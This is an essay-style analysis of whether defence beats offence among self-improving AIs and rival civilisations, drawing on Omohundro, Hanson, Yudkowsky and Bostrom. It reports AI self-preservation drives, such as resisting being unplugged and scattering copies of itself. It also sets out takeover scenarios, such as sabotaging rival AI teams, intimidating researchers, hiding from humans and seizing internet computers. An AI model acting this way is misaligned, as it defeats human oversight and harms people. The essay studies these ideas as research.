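# Whether defence has an advantage over offence among self-improving intelligences, and what that means for peaceful competition

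## The argument and the terms it uses

The offence-defence balance, an idea from the study of war, compares the resources needed to take something with those needed to hold it. Political scientists use it to explain why states arm and fight. A few writers on artificial intelligence and the far future have applied it to rival intelligences that can redesign themselves and might continue until they reach physical limits. The balance between states has shifted back and forth as weapons changed, but new weapons would no longer shift it between intelligences that had nothing left to invent, so it matters a good deal which side it favours.

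One line of argument concerns two self-improving intelligences. The first, the incumbent, has held a planetary system for a long time and has surveyed the matter there, built its power supply and placed its sensors. The second, the latecomer, arrives later or develops later nearby, and could use the same matter and energy. According to the argument, the latecomer would not gain by attacking, because the incumbent can hold it off with fewer resources than the latecomer would need to attack. The argument concludes that, since both can see this, they compete without violence if they compete at all.

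### The premises

A self-improving intelligence is a system that can redesign its own software and hardware to pursue its goals better. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in a conference talk called *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself accordingly. He gave a more exact description at Stanford the following month. The system has models of its own program, the programming language, the logic it uses to reason and the hardware it runs on. It writes and runs code, watches itself doing so, learns from what it sees, and can change any part of itself. He told the audience that no such system existed yet. But in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves once they are advanced enough, because an improvement made now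 helps with everything the system does afterwards.

Technological maturity is the state in which somebody has developed practically every technology that physics permits. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He treats maturity as hypothetical and says discovery should slow well before anyone reaches it, as less remains to be found.

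With these two terms the argument takes four premises.

1. Technology has a ceiling. A party that keeps improving reaches a level that no rival can pass. (For the test of this premise, see "Why an established power might be hard for a later arrival to dislodge".)
2. At equal technology, holding a resource costs less than seizing it. (See "Whether concealment and encryption favour the defender", "How the balance shifts as both sides become more capable", "How distance affects attack and defence in space" and "Weapons that destroy without conquering".)
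3. The incumbent is the one who holds. (See again "Why an established power might be hard for a later arrival to dislodge".)
4. Both sides pursue gain, and both can judge the odds. (See "Whether a defence advantage makes attack unprofitable".)

Attack is therefore not worthwhile, and rivals compete without violence. "What rivals compete for when attack does not pay" covers the forms this competition might take.

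The ceiling is meant to rule out a latecomer with better weapons than a mature incumbent could have. Some of its limits are already known. No signal can travel faster than light. Landauer's principle sets the least heat that a machine must give off when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Mathematics also sets limits. In an abstract, Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, describes even superintelligences as bound by mathematical proof and by the difficulty of breaking codes.

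It is easier to be sure that limits exist than to know where they are. At Stanford, Omohundro recalled one mistake about them. In the 1960s researchers believed that every step of a computation required a minimum amount of energy. In the 1970s they found that only erasing bits does, so a machine that computes reversibly (keeping enough information to run the calculation backwards) can use far less. A latecomer might find a loophole like that before the incumbent does, so the limits protect an incumbent only once it has found all or nearly all such loopholes.

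The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1. A world could just as well reach its ceiling with attack taking fewer resources than defence, and it would then stay that way.

Premise 3 limits the argument in two ways. First, an incumbent holds only what it has occupied and can guard, so a claim to a thousand empty star systems gives it no defender's advantage in any of them. Second, the latecomer also holds its own home ground. If holding territory takes few resources, the latecomer's home is safe from the incumbent for the same reason that the incumbent's home is safe from the latecomer.

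Premise 4 does not require goodwill on either side. It rests on Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems would become rational in the economist's sense, always choosing the action they expect to serve their goals best. He began with the waste that circular preferences cause. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Evolution removes such faults only where they actually harm animals. His example was a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival on its territory and flew at it every day for a month. A self-improving system would look for such faults and remove them before they cause harm. If Omohundro is right about that, it will not keep up an attack that uses more resources than it gains.

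The same reasoning also supplies a motive for war, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter, energy, space and time. In Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro listed ways one system might get another's resources, from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. Such a system keeps to peaceful means only when it would lose more than it gained by using the others. Omohundro had made the same point about people in November 2007, saying that even psychopaths behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain.

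Omohundro's argument supports the first half of premise 4, that both sides pursue gain, better than the second, that both can judge the odds. An agent that wastes nothing has consistent preferences and beliefs, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. He illustrates uncertainty with a horse race, in which different people reasonably give the same horse different chances. Two intelligences could likewise meet all his conditions and each expect to win a war between them.

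### The balance as a ratio

Robert Jervis gave political science its standard definition of the offence-defence balance in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Offence has the advantage when it is easier for a state to beat a neighbour's army and occupy its land than to protect its own, and defence has the advantage when holding territory is easier than advancing and taking it. The security dilemma is a situation in which whatever one state does for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm in turn. Jervis thought the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage, because a state can then make itself safe without building the means to conquer anyone.

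He split the idea into two questions. If a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack, must a state spend more or less than a dollar to offset it? And with both sides' existing forces, is it better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack? The two questions can have opposite answers.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann quantified the first of them in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). Their balance is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed there. A larger ratio favours the defender. They worked it out for particular pairs of states, assuming that both sides plan and fight about as well as they can, and left out which state is richer.

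Among self-improving intelligences, k can stand for the same ratio, the number of units of attacking effort needed to match one unit of defending effort. Defence has the advantage whenever k is above 1. Suppose an incumbent puts 100 units of energy, machinery, computing time or whatever else is scarce into guarding a moon. If k is 3, the latecomer needs more than 300 units to take it. If k is 1, just over 100 is enough, and if k is one half, just over 50.

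The ratio k also determines how much of its strength a party must keep for defence to be safe. If two rivals have 100 units each, each must keep 100/k on guard to be secure against everything the other could send. That is all 100 units if k is 1, about 33 if k is 3, and 10 if k is 10. Any units left over are free for other purposes. By the same arithmetic, a small party can survive beside a large one as long as it has at least 1/k of the large one's strength, or a third if k is 3. MacAskill has this in mind in the Forethought essay when he writes that under strong "defence-dominance" even relatively weak parties can keep their territory against stronger aggressors.

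The arithmetic assumes that the defender can bring all its units to wherever the attack comes. If an incumbent instead spreads 100 units evenly over ten moons, each has 10, and at a k of 3 an attacker with 31 units can take any one of them. A high k also doesn't guarantee that attacking is a bad choice, because it only raises the number of units an attacker needs. If a moon will yield 1,000 units to its owner, a latecomer may still gain by using 301 units to overcome the 100 defending it. So even if holding a moon takes fewer units than seizing it, whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the value of the moon and what else the attacker could have done with its units.

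### What else can look like a defence advantage

An incumbent that nobody attacks may be safe because defending takes fewer resources than attacking, or because it is stronger than its rivals. Discussions of war conflate a defence advantage with several other things that have different causes and different consequences for peace, so a separate example of each is useful.

The armies on the Western Front in 1916 faced a defence advantage by itself. The two sides had broadly similar equipment, and the side that attacked first lost more men. On 1 July, the opening day of the Somme offensive, the British suffered about 57,000 casualties and gained only a strip of ground. Neither side could do much damage far behind the other's lines.

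A lead is superiority in technology or resources that comes from starting earlier. Suppose a fleet of twenty battleships meets a fleet of five on the open sea, because the first country began building sooner. Neither fleet has cover, so k is about 1. They have been in sight of each other for an hour, so firing first makes little difference, and they are fighting for control of a sea lane, which can't be destroyed. The larger fleet wins whether it attacks or defends. A lead therefore doesn't favour peace by itself. For peace in both directions, k has to be larger than the lead. If k is 3 and the incumbent has five times the latecomer's strength, the incumbent is safe from the latecomer but can still take the latecomer's moons.

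Leads among self-improving systems could be very large. In a talk at Stanford, Omohundro described a tabletop factory that the engineer Eric Drexler had designed on paper. It weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour, including, on Omohundro's account, another factory. Drexler, who was in the room, objected that the device could make only a limited class of things. If material were no constraint, a party that switched on one such factory a day before its rival would have 2²⁴ of them, nearly 17 million, when the rival switched on its first. No value of k that anyone has proposed for a battlefield is large enough to offset that lead. MacAskill has a similar worry about countries. In the Forethought essay, he expects that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. The ceiling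 in premise 1 eventually eliminates a lead in technology, but it doesn't reduce a lead in resources.

A first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the other side does. If two equal air forces have their planes parked in the open, whichever takes off first can wreck the other on the ground, but if both get into the air they are even. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields on the morning of 5 June 1967 comes close to this case, though the two air forces were not equal in skill. The advantage doesn't require either side to have a lead, land to be easy to capture or cities to be easy to burn. It can exist alongside a high k, which is why Jervis's two questions need separate answers. Two rivals that could each hold their ground easily once alert may both be tempted to attack before the other is alert.

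Premise 2 is only about seizing a resource, which means getting it in usable form, and not about destroying it, which only deprives the holder. In early 1991 the Iraqi army was losing Kuwait. It was behind its opponents in technology, could no longer surprise them, and could not hold its own lines, but it still set fire to more than 600 oil wells as it left. Destroying a well takes explosives and a few minutes at the wellhead, whereas getting oil from it requires capturing it in working order and keeping it. The same resource can therefore have a k far above 1 against seizure and far below 1 against destruction.

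The holder of a resource can also use the threat of destruction. Mike Linksvayer's blog post *Energy encryption* discusses a scheme of Omohundro's for scrambling an energy supply so that a conqueror could not use it. A reader, Gordon Mohr, replied that a credible threat to destroy the store rather than give it up would be a simpler defence. A latecomer that believed this threat would expect to gain nothing by attacking. This is deterrence, which prevents an attack by making its expected result worse for the attacker than leaving things alone. It would work even if the store were easy to overrun.

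### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some political scientists think the offence-defence balance is a mistaken concept, or at least that it can't explain what its users want it to explain. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber examined railways, modern artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, the technologies most likely to have shifted the balance. He concluded that the supposed shifts explained little about how wars went or why leaders started them. Even classifying weapons as offensive or defensive is hard. A tank can lead an assault or fill a gap in a defensive line, and a border fortress can free troops to attack across the border.

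Stephen Biddle objects in *Military Power* (2004) that results depend more on how armies use their equipment than on the equipment itself. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British trench lines with hardly any tanks, although the machine gun was supposed to have made that impossible. In July 1944 British armoured divisions with command of the air stalled outside Caen, although the tank was supposed to have restored the advantage to the offence. If skill can outweigh the effect of technology in either direction, then "the balance in 1918" or "the balance in 1944" describes very little.

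These are good reasons to distrust statements about the balance of an age, but they have less force against a ratio defined for particular opponents and a particular prize. France and Germany had no single balance in May 1940, because the Maginot Line was hard to attack from the front and the Ardennes forest, where the French had posted weaker troops, was not. But there is an answer to how large a German force would have been needed to capture one particular fort from its garrison, even if nobody knows it to within a division. Glaser and Kaufmann defended their ratio on largely these grounds. The argument about self-improving intelligences needs the term only in this sense, which means that k will have different values for a moon, a store of fuel and a secret.

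Biddle's point about skill also changes when the opponents can rewrite themselves. Armies differ in tactics for decades because tactics depend on training and habit, but a self-improving intelligence's tactical skill is software that it can rewrite. If technology has a ceiling, this kind of skill presumably has one too, and two mature rivals would both be close to it. Glaser and Kaufmann assumed roughly the same about states to keep their definition clean. For self-improving intelligences this is an untested inference, and Biddle's objection still holds in full while either side is learning.

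Lieber and Biddle could at least study wars, but there is no record of fighting between mature intelligences. Any estimate of k for them therefore has to come from physics, the theory of computation and cautious comparison with human cases. Such arguments can sometimes show whether k is above or below 1, but they seldom give a number.

### Where the argument comes from

In his talk of September 2007, Omohundro called the balance between offence and defence among self-improving systems critical, and said that people were only beginning to understand it. He offered the energy-scrambling scheme as one reason why a strong system might prefer to trade with a weak one. He was less hopeful in the abstract of the accompanying paper, where he expected the drive for resources to promote "rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

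The transcripts of Omohundro's conference, Stanford and Foresight talks do not include the part of the argument that says whoever is established first will be safe. On 4 November 2007, at a weekend meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he asked the participants to design the society of the year 2030. He also asked whether every entity should have guaranteed protection from robbery, murder and slavery, and whether unmodified humans, who would be far weaker than most of the others, should have special rights. He said that preventing a single entity from taking over everything would require a limit on how large any entity could grow, and he wanted a constitution that AI systems would help enforce. Someone who believed that entities could always defend what they held would have less need for such a limit.

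Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, offered a more general reason for thinking that the weak might survive. He proposed that posing hard problems is easier than solving them, and that this allows some weaker entities to coexist with stronger ones. This argument distinguishes the parties by strength, not by who came first. He came closest to discussing the incumbent in the 2013 text, where he wrote that a first-mover advantage would push systems to be the first to explore any region of space. That passage leaves open whether the first arrival could keep the region against the second.

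MacAskill combined these ideas in his 2025 Forethought essay. Earlier periods of defence-dominance, those of the castle and the trench, ended when somebody found a new way to attack, but he argued that advanced technology might produce a period that does not end. For that to happen, defence must have the advantage all the way up to technological maturity and also once it is reached. He thought this was most plausible for star systems, in which case the first division of them could last indefinitely. This condition covers premise 2, and he did not try to prove it. In the same year, the AI researcher Beren Millidge examined the physical side of the question, asking how attack and defence would work between civilisations separated by interstellar distances.

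## Why an established power might be hard for a later arrival to dislodge

If premises 1 and 3 are both right, an incumbent at the technological ceiling has every weapon a latecomer could bring, and it also holds the territory.

### What holding the ground gives

Suppose an incumbent has occupied a moon for a thousand years when a latecomer with equally good technology arrives from another star. The incumbent has had time to bury its factories and place its weapons to cover the approaches. It makes fuel and spare parts on the spot, while the latecomer must fight with what it carried until it can build a base. The incumbent knows the terrain, and its sensors surround the moon, so it will probably see the latecomer coming. It also had first choice of the moon's resources, so the richest ore lies behind its defences.

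Some of these advantages fade. The latecomer's supply problem ends once it has factories running on a nearby asteroid, and it gradually learns the terrain as well as the incumbent through its own surveys. The incumbent's preparations last as long as it maintains them, but an attacker can choose when and where to strike, and a factory a kilometre underground cannot move out of the way.

First choice of resources may be an established power's longest-lasting advantage, but only if grabbing and defending them uses up much less than they are worth. The economist Robin Hanson stated this condition in an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If defending mined ore used up more than the ore was worth, the incumbent would end up losing it to somebody else. This advantage therefore depends on premise 2, that holding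 a resource takes less than seizing it, and can't also be evidence for that premise.

### Why the incumbent would defend itself

These advantages matter only if the incumbent is motivated to use them, and Omohundro argues that it would be. His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. The robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't win games while unplugged. It will also protect its computers and money, because losing them would reduce its wins. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time and resources to achieve.

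The 2013 text from Self-Aware Systems describes how such a system would protect itself. It would harden itself physically and keep several error-checked copies of its data in different places, because damage is usually local. It would guard its computers against intrusion and learn to detect deception. It might also scatter copies of itself so that no single loss would be fatal. An incumbent that had done this for a thousand years would be hard to remove from a moon, even if the latecomer won every battle on the surface.

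Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said that they appear unless a system's design explicitly counteracts them. A designer could therefore build a system that lets others switch it off. Even without such a design, a system would give way in some circumstances. According to the 2013 text, a defeated military system would accept changes to its goals if some of the original goals survived, since the alternative is destruction. So an incumbent that expected to lose might negotiate a surrender.

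The drives make it likely that an incumbent will try to defend itself, but they don't reduce the resources it needs to do so. The latecomer has the same drives and wants the ore for the same reasons.

### How a ceiling changes the value of a lead

If the leader begins improving itself five years before the latecomer, and both double in capability every year without limit, the latecomer never catches up. The leader remains 2⁵, or 32, times as capable.

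Now suppose that capability has a ceiling, and that a party that has been improving for t years has reached the fraction 1 − e^(−0.5t) of it. Improvement is fast at first and slows as the party nears the ceiling. The same five-year lead soon gives almost no advantage in capability.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's advantage with yearly doubling | Leader, share of ceiling | Latecomer, share of ceiling | Leader's advantage with a ceiling |
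|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 times | 95.0% | 39.3% | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 32 times | 99.3% | 91.8% | 1.08 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 99.995% | 99.945% | 1.0005 times |

After 20 years, the incumbent's technological lead has disappeared for most purposes. If the incumbent is still safer than the latecomer, the reason must be its position, resources or preparation.

On this curve, the latecomer is always about 12 times as far from the ceiling as the leader, even when both are very close to it. That ratio would matter in a contest decided by remaining flaws. If each side began with a million exploitable faults in its software and removed them at this rate, then after 20 years the leader would have about 45 left and the latecomer about 550. Around year 33 the latecomer would also be down to its last fault. So near the ceiling, a lead may last longer in computer security, where one fault can be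 enough for an attack to succeed, than in engines or armour.

The exponent 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real curve. Some evidence suggests that the ceiling is far above present machines. At Stanford, Omohundro described a mechanical computer that Drexler had designed on paper, deliberately avoiding exotic physics. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres wide and does a billion operations a second on about 60 nanowatts, or roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second per watt. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, manages about 6 × 10¹⁰ per watt in the high-precision arithmetic used for scientific work. Drexler's design is nearly 300,000 times as efficient, a gap of about eighteen doublings. Omohundro regarded it as a lower bound on what is possible. A race that started from today's hardware could look like the unlimited case for years before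 anyone noticed the ceiling.

During those years the leader is safe because it is much stronger than its rival, whether or not defence has an advantage. Suppose the two sides have equal resources, strength in war is proportional to capability, and an attacker must be k times as strong as the defender to win. A leader 32 times as capable as its rival is then safe unless k is below 1/32, and it can conquer the rival unless k is above 32. Between those values, the superiority that keeps the leader safe also lets it attack, and it has a reason to do so while that superiority lasts. The outcome begins to depend on whether defending takes less strength than attacking only when both sides are close to the ceiling and have similar resources.

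### Four cases

An established party seems best able to hold off a later arrival that starts inside its territory, but it does so by attacking. If a new self-improving intelligence ran on computers that the incumbent owns, the incumbent would control its electricity and could read its memory. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, expect the first self-improving AI to stop others from ever starting, perhaps by erasing hard drives, inserting errors in rival teams' code or intimidating researchers with late-night phone calls. The newcomer has no territory to defend, so the incumbent would win even if k were well below 1.

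Such a newcomer could survive by going unnoticed. In the 2008 debate, Hanson considered an AI that needed two years to outgrow the world, with humanity as the incumbent. He wrote that if people could see it after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. He also suggested that an AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. The newcomer would then be an incumbent itself, and having held those computers for years would have done little to protect their previous owners.

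Two equals with separate territories give a fairer test. Premise 3 protects both of them at home, whichever is older, but it doesn't settle how much territory the older one could have claimed before the other appeared. Hair (2011) suggested that the first civilisation in the galaxy might arise so long before the second that it could set the rules for everyone after it. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that influence cannot travel faster than light, so a distant civilisation may develop before it hears anything from the first.

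The same astrophysicist later simulated the problem in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016), scattering civilisations over a ring of the Milky Way about 20,000 to 33,000 light years from its centre. A civilisation joined an older one's group if a signal from the older one could have reached it before it emerged, and if their lifetimes left time for contact. With lifetimes of about 100,000 years and arrival times spread over roughly 100 million years, every civilisation formed its own group unless there were more than 300 civilisations. Even with more than 1,000 civilisations, all arriving within a few million years, the average number of groups settled at about three.

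This is good evidence against a single early power where civilisations die out, but weaker evidence where intelligences don't. Light crosses that ring in about 65,000 years, so an intelligence that lasted indefinitely could get a signal to every rival that arose more than 65,000 years after it. With gaps of millions of years between arrivals, that would be nearly all of them. Forgan reports that one very long-lived early civilisation still failed to unite his model galaxy, but the typical civilisation around it was short-lived. Reaching a rival with a signal would not give the older intelligence control of the rival's star system, though. It would have to occupy the system before the rival arose there or take it from the rival afterwards.

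The claim that an established power is hard to dislodge is weakest when the later arrival has better technology. Herbert Kitchener led an Anglo-Egyptian army against the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. The Mahdists had local supplies, knew the country and outnumbered the invaders by about two to one. Kitchener supplied his army by building a railway across the Nubian Desert. Winston Churchill, who fought in the campaign, devotes a chapter of *The River War* (1899) to the railway. At Omdurman on 2 September 1898, Kitchener's artillery and machine guns killed about 10,000 of the defenders, while about 50 of his own soldiers died.

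At Omdurman, the Mahdists charged across open ground at an army that was waiting for them, so the battle is not a clean measure of a technological lead. The invaders had crossed a desert to take the country, but they defended a position for most of the battle. An incumbent may have to attack to keep its territory.

Two and a half years earlier, at Adwa in Ethiopia, the incumbent had won. An Italian army of under 18,000 met an Ethiopian one of about 100,000, many of whom carried modern rifles that their emperor had bought from European suppliers, including Italy itself. The Mahdists had roughly the same advantages in numbers and terrain as the Ethiopians, so the clearest difference is that Ethiopia had closed much of the gap in weapons. This suggests that, among self-improving intelligences, an incumbent's other advantages help once it is near its opponent's level but may help very little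 when it is far below. Intelligences that had settled a planet a million years before, but had stopped improving early, would be in the Mahdists' position.

An incumbent can also neglect its defences. By June 1667, during a war with the Dutch, Charles II had laid up his largest warships in the river Medway to save money. That month a Dutch fleet broke through the chain across the river, burned three of the biggest ships and towed away the flagship. England had the shipyards, the pilots and the nearest supplies, but had made too little use of them for defence. The raid shows that the ships were easy to destroy or capture, but because the Dutch didn't stay, it doesn't show whether Kent would have been easy to occupy.

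Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a reason to think a self-improving intelligence would not make the same mistake, since a system that removes its own faults before they cause harm will consider every weakness that anyone might later exploit. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise expect even a sole superintelligence to take into account rivals that appear afterwards or arrive from space.

But Omohundro's condition was that removing the weakness must not take too many resources. Under his resource balance principle, described in the Self-Aware Systems text, a system divides its resources so that one more unit would do equal good wherever it went. An incumbent that thinks an attack very unlikely will therefore put few resources into guards, and it will be right to do so given what it knows. If it has 1,000 units and keeps 20 on guard, then at a k of 3 a latecomer needs just over 60 to break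 in, provided it wins before the other 980 can respond. Charles II made roughly this calculation when he was short of money and expected peace. A self-improving intelligence would be less likely to make it carelessly, but it could still be wrong about who might attack.

### Whether one system would outrun all the others

All these cases except the first assume a rival strong enough to be worth considering. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a rival would exist. They argued mainly on a blog they shared in late 2008, and again in person in 2011.

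Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM". His own summary, reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, describes one AI's capability rising over weeks or hours until it is far smarter than anything else and can quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He didn't insist on the speed, and said in 2008 that a rise lasting two years would support the same argument. It matters more that the rise is local, meaning confined to one system. A passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), describes a starting point in which a single AI and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in the design of the AI's software.

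They disagreed mainly about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the basic design that lets a mind learn, and in 2011 he guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build one. His main evidence was the human species. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans and know things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they play no part in science or the economy. A modest change in design had let one species outcompete all the others, including species that had been refining their ways of life for far longer. He expected a self-improving AI to repeatedly make changes of that kind to itself.

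Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, the huge stock of knowledge and routines that a mind or a society accumulates. He used the analogy of a new city in the desert with better streets than New York's. Few people would move there, because New York's strength is the number of people already there doing particular things. As an example of something like self-improvement, he cited Douglas Engelbart's team in California, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

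He also doubted the scale of the growth. He understood the claim to be that an AI would go from insignificance to taking over the world in about a week, which he took to mean growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky answered that he instead imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, and further growth after that. This makes Yudkowsky's claim less extreme, but the disagreement remains, because even a hundredfold lead over everyone else combined would be unprecedented in industry.

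Historical precedent favours Hanson's side of the 2011 debate, with one large exception. He examined the three biggest jumps in economic growth he could identify: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Edinburgh was early in the Industrial Revolution and gained something from it, but didn't take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its regions depended on one another and outsiders could copy them. Hanson estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking territory and about half from their neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. Only the first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, which he attributed to how little the two sides could trade or share. His explanation implies that a lead turns into domination when information doesn't spread to rivals.

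Yudkowsky argued that AI projects resembled species in this respect, saying in 2011 that they mostly wrote their own code and took little from each other. That no longer holds. Google researchers published a network design called the transformer in 2017, and nearly every large language model since has used it or something close to it. But his prediction was about a system that has begun to improve itself, and such a system might keep its discoveries private even if its human builders had published theirs. Yudkowsky also distinguished technologies in which sharing keeps rivals level from those with "upward cliffs", where a single discovery puts its finder out of reach whatever the others have shared. He placed nanotechnology in the first group and AI in the second. Hanson replied that he had yet to see an argument for the cliffs, and neither could point to a measurement that would settle the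 question.

The gap between the first system and the second depends partly on how many teams are racing. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random moments in one year, the second would follow the first by around eight hours. They report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the gap to then grow, because further improvement gets easier, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns to narrow it. Both could be right if the gap grows while each improvement makes the next easier, then shrinks as the systems approach the limit of improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a smaller difference in power could mean a more violent conflict, so a close race would not necessarily be safer.

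### Singletons and decisive advantages

If one party does outrun the rest, the usual term for the result is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then last forever.

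Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could create a singleton but might choose not to. Yudkowsky drew a similar line in 2008, when he wrote that having the option of becoming a singleton implies nothing about shooting or starving anyone. He thought an AI with no regard for others would take the option, and he illustrated the choice with a payoff of 10 for trading with its neighbours and 1,000 for taking everything.

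A leader with a decisive strategic advantage has a superiority greater than k, whatever k is, so the balance between equals is irrelevant. The latecomer can catch up only if it has time to reach the ceiling, and Bostrom pointed out that a party with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for security. On the curve used earlier, with equal resources and a k of 3, a leader five years ahead could overpower the latecomer only during the latecomer's first nine months, but that might be long enough for a leader that was watching for newcomers.

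A singleton has no outside rivals, which Yudkowsky counted as a benefit. If many parties can each attack any other, he wrote, all of them must spend huge amounts of usable energy on defence and deterrence. The arithmetic supports him, at least where rivals might combine. Suppose one unit of defence can hold off k units of attack. With four equal parties of 100 units each, one may have to face 300 units, and if k is 3 it needs all 100 of its own for defence. With ten equal parties, k must be at least 9 for any of them to survive an attack by all the rest. A singleton avoids this use of energy, but as Bostrom noted, if it turns bad, the whole civilisation does too, and no neighbour is left to intervene or take in refugees.

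A singleton only has to be supreme over what it can reach. Bostrom allowed that many could exist in the universe at once, too far apart to affect one another, and that a world government would not be a singleton if independent colonies or aliens were within reach. So if two singletons expanded until they met, both would stop being singletons. By then both might well be close to the limit of possible capability, and their ages would matter less than the resources needed to capture a defended star system.

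## Whether concealment and encryption favour the defender

A latecomer with equal technology has the same engines and armour as the incumbent, but it doesn't automatically know where the incumbent's machines are, what they will do next or which commands they obey. Omohundro argued in two talks in early 2009 that such knowledge takes few resources to protect but many to steal, and that this could let weak intelligences survive beside strong ones. If he is right, premise 2 holds at least for secrets.

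### Omohundro's argument

An intelligence without rivals wastes as little as it can, so it packs its parts closely, keeps few spares and stores its data in a plain, compact form. Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, listed these savings and added that such a system would be "very vulnerable in conflict". An enemy that examined one part of such an orderly structure could predict much of the rest.

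The best design changes when a rival appears. Omohundro's abstract for the 2009 talks describes each side making its structure and movements so complex that competitors must use up resources to sense, represent and compete with it. The slides for one of the talks, *Coopetition in Biology Economics and AI* (Omohundro, 2009), add that this complexity must use few of its owner's resources.

Suppose an incumbent moves its command centre every hour among a million identical vaults. It picks each vault by feeding a short secret number into a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone without the number. The incumbent does one brief calculation, while a latecomer has to inspect half a million vaults on average and must start again when the hour is up. But hiding a machine takes far more resources than hiding a number. The incumbent also had to build a million vaults, and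 a working command centre gives off heat that an empty vault doesn't.

Omohundro also redefined owning matter or energy as knowing where it is and having equipment in place that can influence it. An attack must therefore use information that the defender lacks, or exploit the defender's structure. A defender who sees a projectile in time to respond can catch it and keep its matter and energy, but only if the projectile is slow enough.

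On this account, the attacker also has a reason to hide. If attacks depend on hidden information, easy concealment makes surprise easier too, and a latecomer can encrypt its plans as well as an incumbent can. The defender keeps one advantage, because the attacker has to find what it wants to seize, while the defender can wait until the attack becomes visible. Concealment also makes it harder for either side to show a rival how strong it is.

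When both sides hide and search, they use up resources that neither gets back. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and expected the waste to push them towards a peace agreement. He borrowed one mechanism from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Perfect reasoners who know how many rounds they will play betray from the start. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both betray then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

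Abraham Neyman showed that players can cooperate if they have too little memory to count the rounds. In Omohundro's description of the method, each player must first reproduce a long sequence, a "calling card", and storing it uses up the memory needed for counting. Mature intelligences would have memory to spare, since a counter for a billion rounds needs only 30 bits. Omohundro answered that the gain from one betrayal at the end doesn't justify running even a small counter. That may be true of a small trade, but not if the last betrayal would win something as valuable as a moon.

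In the final step of the argument, Omohundro proposed that a weak party could set a strong one a random problem and cooperate only if the strong party solved it. The weak party could check the answer with little effort. Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 to discourage junk email, works this way. The sender makes about a million guesses to find a number that passes a test, and the recipient checks it with one calculation.

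But a puzzle burdens only someone who wants the reward for solving it. A latecomer that wants the moon and has no interest in cooperation can ignore it. To make the puzzle unavoidable, the weaker party has to use it to protect something the attacker needs, as encryption does. Omohundro wrote only that the asymmetry appears to protect some weaker parties, and only if P does not equal NP.

### Which problems are hard enough

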